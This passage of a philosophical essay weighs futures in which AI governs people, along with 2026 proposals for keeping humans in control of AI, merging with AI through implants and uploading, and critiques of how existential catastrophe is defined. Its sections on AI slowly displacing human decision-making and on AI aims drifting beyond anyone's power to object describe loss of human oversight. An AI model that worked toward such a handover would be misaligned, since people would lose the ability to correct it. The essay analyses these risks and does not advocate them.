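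The reply is right about the standard definitions. Humanity survives in the billionaire scenario, so the outcome is not extinction, but it can still count as a flawed realization, like the world shaped by a single uploaded mind in Bostrom's 2002 paper. The commenter's requirement also implies that some cases of human extinction would not be existential catastrophes. If a cult wanted everyone dead and succeeded, for example, extinction would not count because it would fulfil the cult's goals.

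### What self-government is worth

People who object to these futures may value self-government for different reasons. Some regard it as part of human nature, or of a good human life. Others value it because people who govern themselves usually live better. It can also be a safeguard, since people who can still change course can correct mistakes about what is good.

| Future | As part of a human life | As a means to welfare | As a safeguard against error |
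|---|---|---|---|
| Wards | Lost | Not needed while the AI provides well | Lost |
| Custodians | Mostly unused | Not needed | Kept, if people can notice errors and ask |
| AI citizens | Humans take part but can always lose the vote | Not needed if the majority is kind | Kept, but mostly in the hands of AIs |
| Oligarchs | Lost for all but a dozen | Depends on the rulers' generosity | Depends on a dozen people admitting their mistakes |

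Kulveit and colleagues argue mainly from welfare. They worry that institutions will stop giving people what they want, so much of their case would no longer apply if AI reliably provided it. Davidson's objection is strongest against this argument. It is weaker against Jonas and Kass, who can grant that AI governs better and still regard being governed as a loss. But they have to persuade people who have never much wanted to govern that this is a loss.

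Carlsmith values human control as a safeguard. This fits his refusal to claim that humans have any deep right to power, and it explains why he objects to handing over power too early but does not insist that humans keep it forever. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* similarly treats the danger as permanently losing the ability to change course, rather than AI doing work that people used to do.

Davidson could answer that a wise AI would correct errors better than we do, and that may be true of errors about facts. But errors about what is worth wanting are harder to detect, because the AI would be checking our aims against aims that we gave it or that it acquired in training. If those aims are slightly wrong, nobody outside the system would still have the power to object. Bioconservatives, transhumanists and pluralists all have reason to want someone to keep that power, both against AI and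 against the oligarchs, who could be just as wrong.

### Human control as a line in November 2026

On 30 November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, told a parliamentary committee that nations should agree on one core principle, that "humans must always retain control over AI systems". According to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), he warned that AI might soon improve itself without human direction. Britain would use its presidency of the G20 to seek a "Manchester Compact" with four guardrails:

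- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Developers tell governments and the public about the risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
- The public can be confident that AI is a force for good and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

On the same day, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and Greg Brockman, its president, published *People must remain in control of the future*. They propose limits on how capable superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, may become relative to people. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that developers would have to put safeguards in place before each increase in capability. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*, quotes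 their statement that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its future. They add that even if AI were perfectly aligned, "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control".

That last remark contradicts the idea that alignment makes a handover safe, but it does not show that a handover would be bad, which Davidson disputes. Altman and Brockman want to preserve human control alongside individual agency and freedom, so they seem to value it for more than its results.

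The two statements set different limits on giving control to AI. Burnham's "always" would rule out sharing final authority with AI even if people later made an informed choice to do so, an option Carlsmith wants to keep. OpenAI's limits could loosen as safety techniques and human capabilities improve. Burnham also says that elected governments must shape AI's future, which excludes the oligarchs whom the principle of human control alone would allow. OpenAI wants to avoid concentrated power too, but sees commercial competition as one of the things that prevent it.

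Kulveit and colleagues see competition as the main force displacing people. Their scenario requires only that AI be better or cheaper than people at most jobs, and a limit loose enough to permit any superintelligence would also permit AI like that. The duty to report incidents would not cover this scenario either, because a firm that replaces its last human manager has no incident to report. Burnham's first guardrail comes closest to addressing the problem, but people would have to be able to step in when society as a whole is not working as intended, even if each AI system is.

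Kulveit and colleagues suggest other measures, including a progressive tax on AI revenue whose proceeds go to people, human oversight of key decisions, and AI delegates that faithfully represent individuals. They acknowledge that nobody has a concrete and plausible plan for stopping the process. Mowshowitz supports the tax but expects oversight to fail, because human overseers who slow a system down are likely to lose their jobs to it. *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* recommends passing such a tax early, while governments still depend on the people it would protect.

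## Merging with AI and uploading minds

Some people in the AI industry think that humans can keep their place in a world of superhuman AI only by joining with it. They call this merging, and the word covers four very different things:

- Reliance: people leave much of their thinking to AI, or turn to it for company, but nothing enters their bodies.
- Implants: a device in the head links a living brain to a computer.
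- Gradual replacement: tiny machines take over the work of a person's neurons one at a time, until no biological brain remains.
- Destructive uploading: technicians freeze a brain, slice and scan it, and run a model of it on a computer.

### What exists in 2026

Many people already rely on AI, which Torres (2026), in *The “Merge” With AI Has Already Begun*, treats as an early form of merging. Torres reports that ChatGPT has 900 million weekly users and that 72% of American teenagers use AI for companionship. When Torres asked a class of 350 students whether they knew of a classmate who had used a chatbot to write a whole assignment, two thirds raised their hands. This is weak evidence of how many students cheat, since those who raised their hands may all have had the same few people in mind.

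Torres fears that students are losing the ability to think critically, but the evidence is mixed. *The association between generative AI use and university students’ critical thinking* describes a randomised trial that compared students helped by ChatGPT with students helped by a human expert. The two groups wrote about equally good essays, but the ChatGPT group did less to monitor and direct their own work. Other studies have found modest gains in complex thinking when AI gives students feedback and alternatives to compare.

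Brain implants are not new either. Deep brain stimulation, which treats Parkinson's disease and other conditions with electrical pulses, has helped more than 244,000 patients since 1997, according to *Payers, Proof, and Public Trust* (Jha, Liu and colleagues, 2026). Implants that connect a brain to a computer are much rarer. *Clinical safety assessment of implanted brain-computer interfaces* (Xing, Zhang and Tu, 2026) cites one count of 67 people in long-term trials between 1998 and 2023, and a broader count of 214.

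One of the most capable brain–computer interfaces belongs to a 45-year-old man with ALS, a disease that has paralysed him and made his speech very hard to understand. *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface* (Card, Singer-Clark and colleagues, 2026) reports that he used it at home for more than 3,800 hours over nearly two years. Electrodes in the speech area of his brain detect his attempts to speak, and AI software turns the signals into text at an average of 56 words a minute. He can also use the device to move a cursor, and he has kept a full-time job. It restores abilities that most people have, and it puts no knowledge or ideas into his brain.

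In November 2026 Neuralink, which Elon Musk founded, announced that the US regulator had approved the country's "first pivotal trial" of an implanted brain-computer interface, the kind of study a company needs before it can apply to sell a device. The regulator has not approved the implant itself (Silverman, 2026, *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain*). A rival, Synchron, was preparing its own pivotal trial in June, according to Tech Times' *Synchron Brain Implant Targets 2026 Pivotal Trial for First FDA-Approved BCI* (2026). China had already approved the sale of a device in March that helps people with a certain spinal cord injury grasp objects (The Standard, *China approves market launch of brain computer interface medical device*).

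Neuralink's first patient, Noland Arbaugh, has an implant that reads signals from the brain area that controls movement and lets him steer a cursor. *The Merge*, Vance's article in LIFE magazine, overstates this when it says he would have AI "fused right into his brain". Merge Labs, a startup that Sam Altman co-founded, wants to combine biological and artificial intelligence. It has raised $252 million, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI invests in Merge Labs, a brain-computer interface startup*, but does not yet have a product that combines the two.

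Gradual replacement and destructive uploading are still conjecture, and nobody has uploaded a human being. In *Mind Uploading*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2014) describes how a tiny robot might carry out gradual replacement by attaching itself to one neuron, learning to imitate it, taking its place, and moving on to the next.

### Altman's case for merging

In *The Merge*, Altman wrote in 2017 that the process had already begun, because phones told people what to do and social media determined how they felt. It might continue with electrodes in the brain, or with everyone becoming close friends with a chatbot. His argument runs roughly as follows:

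1. Unless we destroy ourselves first, people will build AI that is more intelligent than they are.
2. Humans and AI will then resemble two species that both want to be dominant, when only one can be.
3. Two such species will come into conflict.
4. If they merge, they can become one team whose members care about one another.
5. A merge is therefore probably the best outcome available to us.

Altman guesses that if there is no merge, humans will be the "biological bootloader" for digital intelligence. A bootloader is the small program that starts a computer and then has no further function. In 2025 he still expected a merge, writing that it "happens slowly", according to TechRadar's *We are past the event horizon*.

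In 2017 Altman thought probably nobody could stop this progress. If developers kept to the limits that he and Greg Brockman have since proposed, people would have more time and less need to merge.

The fourth step is the weakest. Conflict comes from incompatible aims, and connecting two minds does not give them the same aims. Humans belong to one species and still fight wars with each other. If engineers could make the AI half of a merged person care about the human half, they could presumably make a separate AI care about humans too, so peace would not require merging.

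Another argument for merging is that it would help people keep up with AI. Hyperdimensional's *Humanity's Next Leap* argues that people will probably need to augment their brains to cope with the information, invention and complexity that AI will produce. But an implant that speeds up communication with an AI does not necessarily speed up thinking. Suppose a company director has an implant that connects her to an AI making 10,000 business decisions a day, and she has time to consider 100. She controls at most 1% of the decisions, and the AI chooses which ones she sees. A rival who leaves every decision to an AI will move faster. Chalmers expects that matching the speed and capacity of machines would probably mean giving up our biological core entirely.

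We can test whether the director is in control by asking whether the company would act differently if she wanted something different. Hyperdimensional imagines an AI that reads a user's brain data, expresses the user's wishes better than the user could, and writes the essay the user had in mind. If the user would have accepted any plausible essay as the intended one, approving it gives the user very little control. Altman's own example of the early merge also fails this test, because he says he found the algorithms on his phone very hard to resist. In a merge like that, AI could make decisions that are still credited to a human.

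Uploaded people might avoid the problem, because they could think faster and keep adding to their abilities. If they were still the same people, broad humanity would remain in control, although no member of *Homo sapiens* would be. Torres predicts that billionaires would reserve uploading for themselves. In that case, a few former humans would control everyone else.

### Whether an upload would be conscious

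Chalmers separates the question of whether an upload will be conscious from the question of whether it will be the same person as the original. Some philosophers think that only biological systems can be conscious, so no upload could be. Functionalists think that consciousness depends on how the parts of a system affect one another, whatever they are made of.

Chalmers defends functionalism by imagining a woman whose neurons are gradually replaced with artificial ones that respond to every signal exactly as the originals did. She behaves as she always has and keeps saying that she is conscious. If her consciousness disappeared suddenly, replacing a single neuron, or even part of one, could end it. If it faded, then halfway through she might see only in black and white while sincerely describing the colours of a sunset. Chalmers finds both possibilities very hard to believe and concludes that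 she would remain conscious.

His argument assumes that a computer can reproduce everything relevant that a neuron does. Someone who thinks consciousness is biological can also accept that the woman's consciousness would fade. Her reports would not refute this, because her artificial neurons would produce the same reports whether or not she felt anything.

In *The Future of the Mind*, the philosopher Susan Schneider (2019) prefers to wait for evidence. She suggests putting chips into the parts of the brain that underlie consciousness. If patients notice nothing missing, we have reason to believe that chips of that material can support consciousness. This test could detect a chip that worked badly, but it would miss one that reproduced all of a neuron's effects on behaviour without helping to produce experience, because the patient would still report that everything was fine.

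### Whether it would be the same person

A conscious upload could still be somebody else. If you had a twin who matched you molecule for molecule, the two of you would have the same kinds of experience, but you would still die if someone killed you and spared the twin.

Chalmers gives two arguments about a man called Dave. In the first, a scan uploads Dave's mind without harming his brain, so there are two conscious beings, BioDave and DigiDave. BioDave seems to be Dave, who keeps his house and friends, and DigiDave seems to be a copy. If so, it is hard to see how destroying BioDave would turn the copy into Dave.

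In the second argument, surgeons replace 1% of Dave's brain each month. He seems to survive each replacement, so the fully artificial man at the end of 100 months is still Dave. If he can survive the process over 100 months, perhaps he can survive it over a few minutes, or all at once.

The arguments lead to opposite conclusions about destructive uploading. Chalmers leans towards thinking that people would survive it, but he would hesitate to try it himself. He is reasonably confident that they would survive gradual replacement. He cites a 2009 survey that asked 931 professional philosophers about a similar case, a teletransporter that destroys a person and builds a duplicate from new matter. 38% accepted or leaned towards the view that the passenger survives, and 31% accepted or leaned towards the view that the passenger dies.

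Weber, in *Selective Optimism about Mind-Uploading*, argues that it is reasonable to accept gradual replacement and reject copying from a scan. A tree can lose its leaves and grow new ones, but if something replaced all its cells in an instant, the result would be a new tree. Weber thinks speed matters because, during a gradual change, the tree's earlier states help cause its later ones from within. A copy built from a scan has little or no such connection to the original.

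Schneider sees a danger even in adding chips to a brain that stays conscious. Someone might get one chip for memory, another to connect to the internet, and then many more. Schneider warns in *Mind design* that after too many changes, the person who remains may not be the one who bought the first chip, and that people may end their lives this way without knowing it. Chalmers is less worried, as long as each stage is psychologically continuous with the one before.

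Derek Parfit thought that what matters is a kind of psychological continuity rather than identity, and that you can have this continuity with more than one later person. In one of his examples, surgeons put the two halves of your brain into two bodies, and both people wake up with your memories and character. They are two different people, so they cannot both be you. Yet if only one half had been transplanted, you would probably have said that you survived, and it seems odd that you would die because the second transplant also worked.

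If Parfit is right, destructive uploading might preserve nearly everything that makes survival worth wanting, even if the upload is not strictly the same person. Walker argues similarly in *Personal Identity and Uploading*, distinguishing a type, such as a novel, from its tokens, the individual copies. Burning one copy destroys a token, but the novel survives in other copies. Walker accepts that uploading destroys the token and thinks that preserving the type may be worth it. Neither argument helps if the upload feels nothing, because nobody would be there to experience the life that continued.

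### Deaths that no record would show

Suppose destructive uploading becomes cheap and everyone on Earth chooses it. Each upload keeps its original's name, bank account and job, remembers the original's childhood, and says the procedure went well. If the uploads are not the people they replaced, or are not conscious, then everyone has died, even though official statistics record almost no deaths.

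If gradual uploading were fatal, people would have little reason to suspect it. Chalmers predicts that once people had seen friends and relatives upload gradually and seem unchanged, the belief that it killed them would come to seem "faintly ridiculous". He may be right, but people would think the same even if the procedure were fatal. Anyone who still raised doubts would also have to claim that apparently healthy neighbours had died.

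The risk that uploads are never conscious differs from the risk of a dangerous operation. If an operation kills one patient in five and eight billion people have it, 1.6 billion die, and the survivors find out and stop. Suppose instead that all eight billion upload, with a 20% chance that uploads are never conscious. The expected number of deaths is the same, but if uploads are not conscious, everyone dies and nobody finds out.

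If uploading fails to preserve the original people, how bad the outcome is depends on whether the uploads are conscious. If they are conscious but are new people, the procedure has caused the greatest loss of life in history. This need not be an existential catastrophe under the standard definitions, because conscious, intelligent life from Earth continues and may flourish. If the uploads feel nothing, the result is a world of unconscious machines, which almost everyone should call an existential catastrophe.

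Two variations on the case show that neither loss depends on valuing *Homo sapiens*. In the first, the clinic destroys each person and grows a new human body from their cells, with a brain built to match the scan. If copying is not survival, everyone has died even though the species continues. In the second, gradual replacement works as Chalmers hopes, and the species ends without anyone dying. The undetected deaths are bad because they end the lives of people who wanted to go on living, and perhaps end experience altogether. Transhumanists who care nothing for species membership therefore have as much reason as anyone to fear them.

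The worry that uploading kills the original person may not extend to gradual replacement of the brain. Our bodies already replace much of the matter in our brains over the years, and Chalmers points out that if gradual replacement kills people slowly, this ordinary turnover might be killing us too. Most of us are not troubled by that, so perhaps we should not be troubled by the artificial version. This argument assumes that the new parts work as well as the old ones, including in whatever way produces consciousness, and it does not apply to uploading that requires slicing up the brain.

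The danger comes mainly from everyone uploading. A woman with a week to live risks only that week by uploading and might gain centuries, while a healthy thirty-year-old risks fifty years. If only the dying uploaded and the procedure failed to preserve them, comparatively little life would be lost, and biological humans would remain to carry on if the mistake were ever discovered.

### Verdicts on the four forms

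The following verdicts assume that nearly everyone adopts the form of merging in question and that nobody can reverse it.

| Form | Bioconservative criterion | Transhumanist criterion | Pluralist criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliance | A catastrophe if people no longer think or take responsibility for themselves | A catastrophe if dependence prevents people and their successors from developing further | A catastrophe if people can no longer question or change how they live |
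| Implants | Not a catastrophe if they restore lost abilities; radical enhancement depends on what it removes | Not a catastrophe, unless whoever controls the implants holds people back | Not a catastrophe while people can refuse them or use them in different ways |
| Gradual replacement | A catastrophe if a mortal, bodily life is irreplaceable, even if everyone survives | Not a catastrophe if the people stay conscious and free to develop | Not a catastrophe if many ways of life remain open |
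| Destructive uploading | The same, and everyone may also have died | A catastrophe if uploads are not conscious; disputed if they are new people | A catastrophe if uploads are not conscious; otherwise it depends on their freedom and variety |

Bioconservatives have no reason to object to an implant that lets a paralysed man talk to his family. Kass's doubts about putting a physics textbook on a brain chip apply equally to a student who hands in a chatbot's essay, although nothing has entered the student's body. For Kass, then, some kinds of reliance on AI may be worse than some implants.

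Transhumanists disagree most about uploads that are conscious but are not the same people as the originals. Shiller could welcome them as successors with better lives. Those who want people alive today to become posthuman would say the procedure had killed the people it was meant to help.

If uploading killed everyone but each person's upload carried on their work, friendships and traditions, the network of human projects would continue. This is uncomfortable for pluralists who follow Adams, because they could condemn the deaths but could not call the outcome an existential catastrophe on the ground that human projects had ended.

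Pluralists have more to fear from minds that fuse. Torres expects uploads to share memories so freely that they become one hive mind. Uploading need not lead to this, since one can copy files without combining them, but people might choose it. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Merge We're Not Ready For* (2026) considers science-fiction cases in which people merge until far fewer remain, or at the extreme only one. A single mind could hardly contain the range of independent lives that pluralists want to keep open. Hyperdimensional expresses hope that people will be able to opt out of the merge, but also uncertainty about whether they can. People would have little real choice if refusing an implant made them unemployable.

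### Where enhancement becomes replacement

Torres accepts that humans have been merging with technology since the first stone tools, and has no objection to pacemakers or cochlear implants. The article distinguishes technologies that enhance "humanity as humanity" from those that would replace the human condition with a posthuman one. Torres objects to the second kind, which includes uploading, and regards heavy reliance on chatbots as a small step in that direction.

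The line cannot depend on whether a technology is inside the body, because a pacemaker is inside it and a chatbot is outside. It also cannot depend on whether the technology restores an ability or adds one, because stone tools and writing gave people new abilities.

Combining human thought with machinery cannot be the boundary either, if the philosopher Andy Clark is right. In *Extending Minds with Generative AI* (2025), he writes that it is "our basic nature to build hybrid thinking systems". His best-known example is Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and relies on a notebook to remember things. *Enacting Media* explains that, in theories of the extended mind, such a notebook can literally be part of a person's mind if it is reliable, trusted and easy to reach. By that standard, some people's phones may already be part of their minds, and merging with AI would continue something humans have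 always done.

Clark's argument makes it hard to call every merge unnatural, but it does not show that every merge is safe. Otto's notebook contains what Otto put there, and nobody else can rewrite it overnight, whereas a chatbot produces new material and its owner can change it at any time. *Generative midtended cognition and Artificial Intelligence* (Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo, 2024) places work with generative AI somewhere between creating a thing intentionally and extending one's mind with a tool. Clark's argument is also about adding to a brain. The notebook serves as part of Otto's memory only while Otto is there to use it.

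Dependence on technology is another possible boundary. Torres suggests that students who suddenly lost access to AI might experience it as a serious but reversible form of brain damage. But complete dependence on a technology is not always regrettable. Xing and colleagues describe a woman whose brain implant was her only way to start a conversation for more than three years. The implant gave her more of an ordinary human life. The important question is whether people depend on a technology to live such a life or have stopped living one because of it, and answering it requires a view of what a human life should include.

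Torres also says that uploads would be so different from us that we would classify them as a new species. That is a fairly clear boundary, but crossing it matters only to someone who already values *Homo sapiens* or the way its members live.

People who disagree about human nature can still accept survival as the line between enhancement and replacement. A technology cannot enhance someone who no longer exists, so destructive uploading is replacement if it kills the person. But if Dave survives the gradual replacement of his brain, this test counts the process as enhancement, whereas Torres would say that it replaced his humanity. To defend that view, Torres would have to explain what Dave lost by giving up his biology and why that loss outweighs what he gained.

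## Whether the definitions assume a disputed human essence

Torres's line between enhancing humanity and replacing it depends on what humanity is. Critics say the same of the standard definitions of existential catastrophe, which they accuse of resting on a disputed view of what human beings essentially are. The accusation combines four claims:

- The definitions assume that *Homo sapiens* has an essence.
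- They make intelligence or moral agency the essence of humanity instead.
- They give humanity a built-in goal, technological maturity.
- They present one group's values as everyone's.

Any of these could be true while the others are false.

### A species essence

The claim about species is the easiest to answer because Bostrom, Ord and Greaves all reject defining humanity by biological species, so none of them needs to say what members of the species have in common.

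Even the narrow definition does not require an essence, because biologists can identify members of the species by descent. Cremer and Kemp (2024), in *Democratising Risk*, prefer to study *Homo sapiens* for practical reasons. Researchers can observe existing humans and ask them what future they want, which they cannot do with posthumans. Cremer and Kemp object that Bostrom's definition has too little to do with humans.

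Højme (2019), in *Whose Survival?*, objects that the phrase "Earth-originating intelligent life" treats humanity as one thing that survives or progresses as a whole, and so hides the differences between actual people. Højme draws on the philosopher Theodor Adorno, who held that no general concept fully captures the things it covers, and on Judith Butler, who asks whose lives would count as a loss if they ended. Butler thinks that the deaths of people with no secure food or shelter, and no institution to support them, are often not treated as a loss.

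In Højme's example, an asteroid will hit the Earth in six months and the only escape is a small fleet of spacecraft. The rich, the powerful and the well connected would probably get the seats. If their colony flourished, humanity would have survived by Bostrom's definition, regardless of who had been left behind.

This is a real gap, but it has nothing to do with essences. The passengers are *Homo sapiens*, so the narrow definition gives the same result. Adorno's point also applies to every general term, including the "actual lives" that Højme wants people to care about. The example is better evidence that an outcome can be bad even if humanity survives, as the case of the murderous uploads also suggests.

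### Intelligence as the essence

*The Existential Roots of Existential Risk*, a chapter of Schuster and Woods's book *Calamity Theory* (2021), discusses an argument by the cultural theorist Claire Colebrook. She thinks Bostrom defines humanity by intelligence, so that only the loss of intelligence counts as extinction. On that definition, killing people who lacked it would be "merely" genocide. Colebrook connects this with a long history in which people who considered themselves more intelligent took the land and lives of others.

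Bostrom's test applies to a form of life as a whole and does not rank individuals. A newborn cannot develop science or technology, but she belongs to a form of life that can. The test also has no degrees, so a population that barely passes is as much a part of humanity as a superintelligent one. Bostrom's 2013 paper defines intelligence, although Schuster and Woods say that he never really does. The paper also denies that intelligence is enough for a good future, so it does not treat intelligence as the highest value.

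Colebrook's worry has more force in another case. Suppose a virus takes away the capacity for language and science from everyone alive and all their descendants. The survivors still look after their children, make music and enjoy one another's company. On Bostrom's wording, humanity is extinct because no intelligent life from Earth remains. That would be a very strange conclusion when billions of people are living this way.

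The narrow definition handles this case better. So does a definition in terms of lost value, because it lets anyone call the virus a catastrophe without denying that the survivors are human. Ord's definition probably avoids the problem too, since it is most naturally read as requiring successors, but not existing humans, to be moral agents. That requirement could still exclude successors who felt joy and pain but could not tell right from wrong.

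Bostrom's test is therefore open to criticism, but it is not an essence in the traditional sense, which is supposed to make a thing what it is whatever anyone's purposes are. Bostrom chose the test because he thought it came closer than species membership to what matters. Similarly, lawmakers who set the voting age at eighteen draw a line for a purpose, without claiming that people's nature changes at that age. Critics can argue that the line is in the wrong place without accusing the lawmakers of a metaphysical mistake.

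### A built-in goal

A *telos* is the end towards which a thing naturally develops, as an acorn develops into an oak. Højme thinks that transhumanists have made the posthuman condition into a secular *telos* for all of humanity. Schuster and Woods similarly read Bostrom as holding that remaining merely human would be an existential failure. Cremer and Kemp say that, under Bostrom's classes of existential catastrophe, the core of such a catastrophe is failing to reach and maintain technological maturity, and that anything short of fully exploiting the available matter is a failure.

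Some of this is overstated. Under the 2013 classes, a society can be mature without using all its capabilities, and people who could enhance themselves can choose not to.

Permanent stagnation is harder to defend as a class of existential catastrophe. Cremer and Kemp compare a future in which a nuclear war soon kills everyone with one in which people live sustainably and equitably for a billion years without major technological progress. Both are existential catastrophes by Bostrom's definition, but Cremer and Kemp doubt that many people would see them as morally equivalent.

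Bostrom could reply that two outcomes can belong to the same class without being equally bad. But the 2013 paper describes the other classes as of "comparable seriousness" to extinction, because they could involve similarly enormous losses of expected value. A billion good years on Earth are comparable in seriousness to extinction only if we measure both against the far larger number of people who might live in space or on computers.

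Bostrom values maturity because it provides means that can serve many different ends. A civilisation with more energy, materials and knowledge can achieve more of whatever turns out to be good. Parents reason the same way when they save for a child's education before knowing what the child will want to study. This reasoning does not require any belief about humanity's natural purpose.

The weakness is that some goods do not grow with resources, and acquiring resources may damage those goods. As Schuster and Woods present him, Jonas thinks that we have no duty to perfect future people or to end all work and suffering, and that people can be responsible only for what can change and perish. Someone who agrees with him may see technological maturity as unnecessary, or as a threat.

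Bostrom also argues from safety, comparing humanity to a rocket in midair, which cannot hover for long because it will run out of fuel. The crew should burn fuel faster to escape the Earth's gravity rather than try to save it by hovering. Yet a rocket could stand on its launch pad for a long time before wind and weather destroyed it, and the contented farmers are more like a rocket that has landed. The comparison gives them reason to worry about the distant day when the Earth becomes uninhabitable, but not to think they have failed in the meantime.

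Including permanent stagnation therefore builds a disputed goal into the definition, although the goal rests on a claim about useful means rather than human nature. One could easily remove it by counting a failure to reach technological maturity as a catastrophe only when the lack of technology causes the loss of most of the future's value, as in Greaves's definition.

### Values presented as everyone's

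Cremer and Kemp call the dominant approach to existential risk "techno-utopian". In their account, it combines transhumanism with total utilitarianism, the view that we should aim for the greatest possible sum of well-being, and strong longtermism, the view that effects on the far future should often decide what we do now. They think few people hold all three views. In one survey, 23.6% of philosophers identified with consequentialism, the family of views that includes utilitarianism. A 2007 survey of the World Transhumanist Association received 760 responses, 90% of them from men, and the median age of respondents was in the early thirties.

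These figures show that members of a transhumanist association are not typical of humanity, but not how many other people would accept some transhumanist premises. Cremer and Kemp say that number is unknown. They accept that an unpopular view can be correct, but they argue that relying on one unusual view is risky when nobody knows which view is right.

Bostrom states his utilitarian assumptions openly and adds reasons that might appeal to people who don't share them. He says that an existential catastrophe would frustrate many strong preferences, that we may owe it to our ancestors to pass on what they left us, and that God, if he made the world and the human species, might be displeased to see us destroy them.

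Cremer and Kemp answer that such reasons explain why people with different moral views should fear extinction, but not why they should accept that most of what matters lies in the far future. The example of the farmers supports this, since they hand on what they inherited and destroy nothing. A believer might even say that redesigning human beings destroyed the masterpiece. Bostrom's additional reasons therefore support wide agreement about extinction but much less agreement about anything else.

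His comparison with "democracy" is a better defence, because it shows how a definition can be partly evaluative without containing one group's values. Two people may share the concept of democracy but disagree about whether a country with fair elections and a jailed opposition leader is one, because they give different weight to elections and civil liberties. Likewise, Kass and a transhumanist can both understand the idea of a future that realises only a small part of the possible value, but disagree about whether universal enhancement would lead to one.

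This defence works for flawed realization and subsequent ruination, but not for permanent stagnation, because that has a descriptive test. Anyone who uses an evaluative definition also has to say, in practice, what is valuable. Cremer and Kemp think that Ord's abstract word "potential" ends up with a transhumanist meaning. The last chapter of *The Precipice* discusses expansion into space at length. The book also counts a permanent return to life without agriculture as an existential catastrophe, and Cremer and Kemp complain that Ord does not explain why this should matter to people who care most about virtue, freedom or equality. They think Bostrom's more explicit definition has one advantage, that readers can identify and reject its values.

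Ord would like to postpone the question of value until humanity has made itself safe and can spend a long time reflecting on what its potential is. Cremer and Kemp object that nobody can tell whether humanity's potential is safe without knowing what that potential is. They grant that some threats, such as an asteroid strike, would ruin almost any future anyone might want. But a permanent ban on enhancement is a threat on one view and a safety measure on another, so people would have to choose between values before the reflection began.

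Bostrom has also suggested letting a superintelligent AI help choose values, with people reviewing its answer. Højme points out that the reviewers would themselves disagree about values.

The appeal to moral uncertainty is meant to help people who cannot settle these disagreements. Bostrom imagines an event whose only effect is to reduce biodiversity, without harming any being that matters morally. If we are unsure whether biodiversity is valuable for its own sake, but sure that losing it would do no good, we have a reason to prevent the event. This reasoning is sound, but it works only when we are sure that the event would do no good. On some views universal enhancement would be very good, and on others a permanent ban would be, so uncertainty alone does not give us enough reason to prevent either.

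Bostrom's description of humanity's goal is not neutral, although his broader advice to keep our options open sounds acceptable to everyone. He wants humanity to reach a state of "far greater intelligence", knowledge and judgement, with better coordination, more powerful technology and uncorrupted values. If people reached that state by enhancing themselves, a bioconservative could say that they had already made the disputed change, and that their approval of it showed how corrupted their values had become. A transhumanist could likewise say that if generations who grew up under a ban on enhancement approved of the ban, their approval showed how corrupted their values were.

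### Whether the critics need an essence too

Torres objects that the merge would change "the very nature of being human". This objection does not have to assume a human essence, though it sounds as if it does. Torres could mean traits that are typical of humans, such as having a body, growing old and being a separate individual, and argue that these are worth keeping. Hull's argument against a species essence would then not apply. But this is a claim about value, and it needs as much defence as a transhumanist's claim that we could do better without these traits.

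Schuster and Woods explicitly reject essences. They write in the existentialist tradition of Kierkegaard, Heidegger and Simone de Beauvoir, which starts from the experience of living in a body, with no guarantee that things will go well. On their account, caring about anything is closely connected to being mortal and vulnerable to loss. They accuse Bostrom of wanting to "de-existentialize" people by putting them under a superintelligence that would solve every problem for them.

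Mortality and exposure to loss largely take the place of a human essence in this argument, because people have to keep them to live in the way that Schuster and Woods value. It is doubtful that transhumanists could remove them. Schuster and Woods quote the philosopher Emmanuel Lévinas, who thought that a being without anxiety would be infinite and that the idea of such a being is self-contradictory. If he was right, nobody could create one. Even posthumans who lived for a million years would be finite and would still have friends and projects to lose.

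Schuster and Woods also discuss an objection from the philosopher Ray Brassier, who asks what is reasonable about accepting birth, suffering and death as unchangeable facts. He denies that there is a delicate balance between what people are given and what they make of it, and he wants to use technology to remake the human condition in the interests of justice. Schuster and Woods reply that even without such a balance, people might be wrong to revise everything, because the technologies for remaking human beings could escape collective control and leave later generations unable to revise anything.

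That reply does not assume a human essence, and it comes close to the pluralist criterion because it protects people's power to change course. It does not protect a short life or a vulnerable body for its own sake. Schuster and Woods seem to accept this, since they allow that people might welcome some kinds of superintelligence, which could even expand the conditions for care. Cremer and Kemp need even fewer assumptions about human nature, because they only have to decide which beings to study. The critics can therefore avoid essentialism as easily as Bostrom can, but both sides then have to defend their views about what is worth keeping.

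### Alternative definitions

No definition can remove that disagreement because, as Greaves explains, people with different values may agree about which events are existential catastrophes but disagree about how bad they are, or agree that existential catastrophes are terrible but disagree about which events qualify.

Suppose that universal enhancement replaces *Homo sapiens* with a new species. If an existential catastrophe is defined as the end of *Homo sapiens*, Kass and a transhumanist can agree that this is one, even if the transhumanist welcomes it. If it is defined as the loss of most of the future's value, they can agree that an existential catastrophe would be terrible but disagree about whether universal enhancement would cause one. Greaves thinks neither definition is clearly better for discussion.

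| Remedy | Universal enhancement | Permanent ban | What people would still dispute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count only the extinction of *Homo sapiens* | A catastrophe, if the descendants are a new species | Not a catastrophe | Whether this extinction is bad |
| Keep an openly evaluative definition | Depends on what is valuable | Depends on what is valuable | Which futures lose most of the value |
| State the view behind each verdict | A catastrophe on some bioconservative views | A catastrophe on many transhumanist views | Which view to act on |
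| Report separate endpoints | Extinction without collapse | None, unless the authority takes away people's influence | Which endpoints to list, and how much each matters |
| Decide democratically | Depends on the vote | Depends on the vote | Who may vote, and whether later voters can reverse the result |

Counting only the extinction of *Homo sapiens* would make research simpler. A biologist could estimate the chance that a virus would kill everyone without deciding how bad that would be. Cremer and Kemp want researchers to separate the study of extinction risks and global catastrophes from the ethics of extinction and of different forms of society. They suggest that some scholars may choose to study extinction alone. But an extinction-only definition would exclude a permanent world dictatorship, which almost everyone who uses the concept of existential catastrophe wants to include.

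Greaves reports that Ord and Cotton-Barratt also see possible advantages in a purely descriptive definition, for example in scientific settings that discourage evaluative language. She would keep the concept evaluative and use it to choose particular events, such as a regime using AI to make itself permanent. Scientists could then study those events in more neutral terms. This approach seems better, because someone has to judge which events are worth studying.

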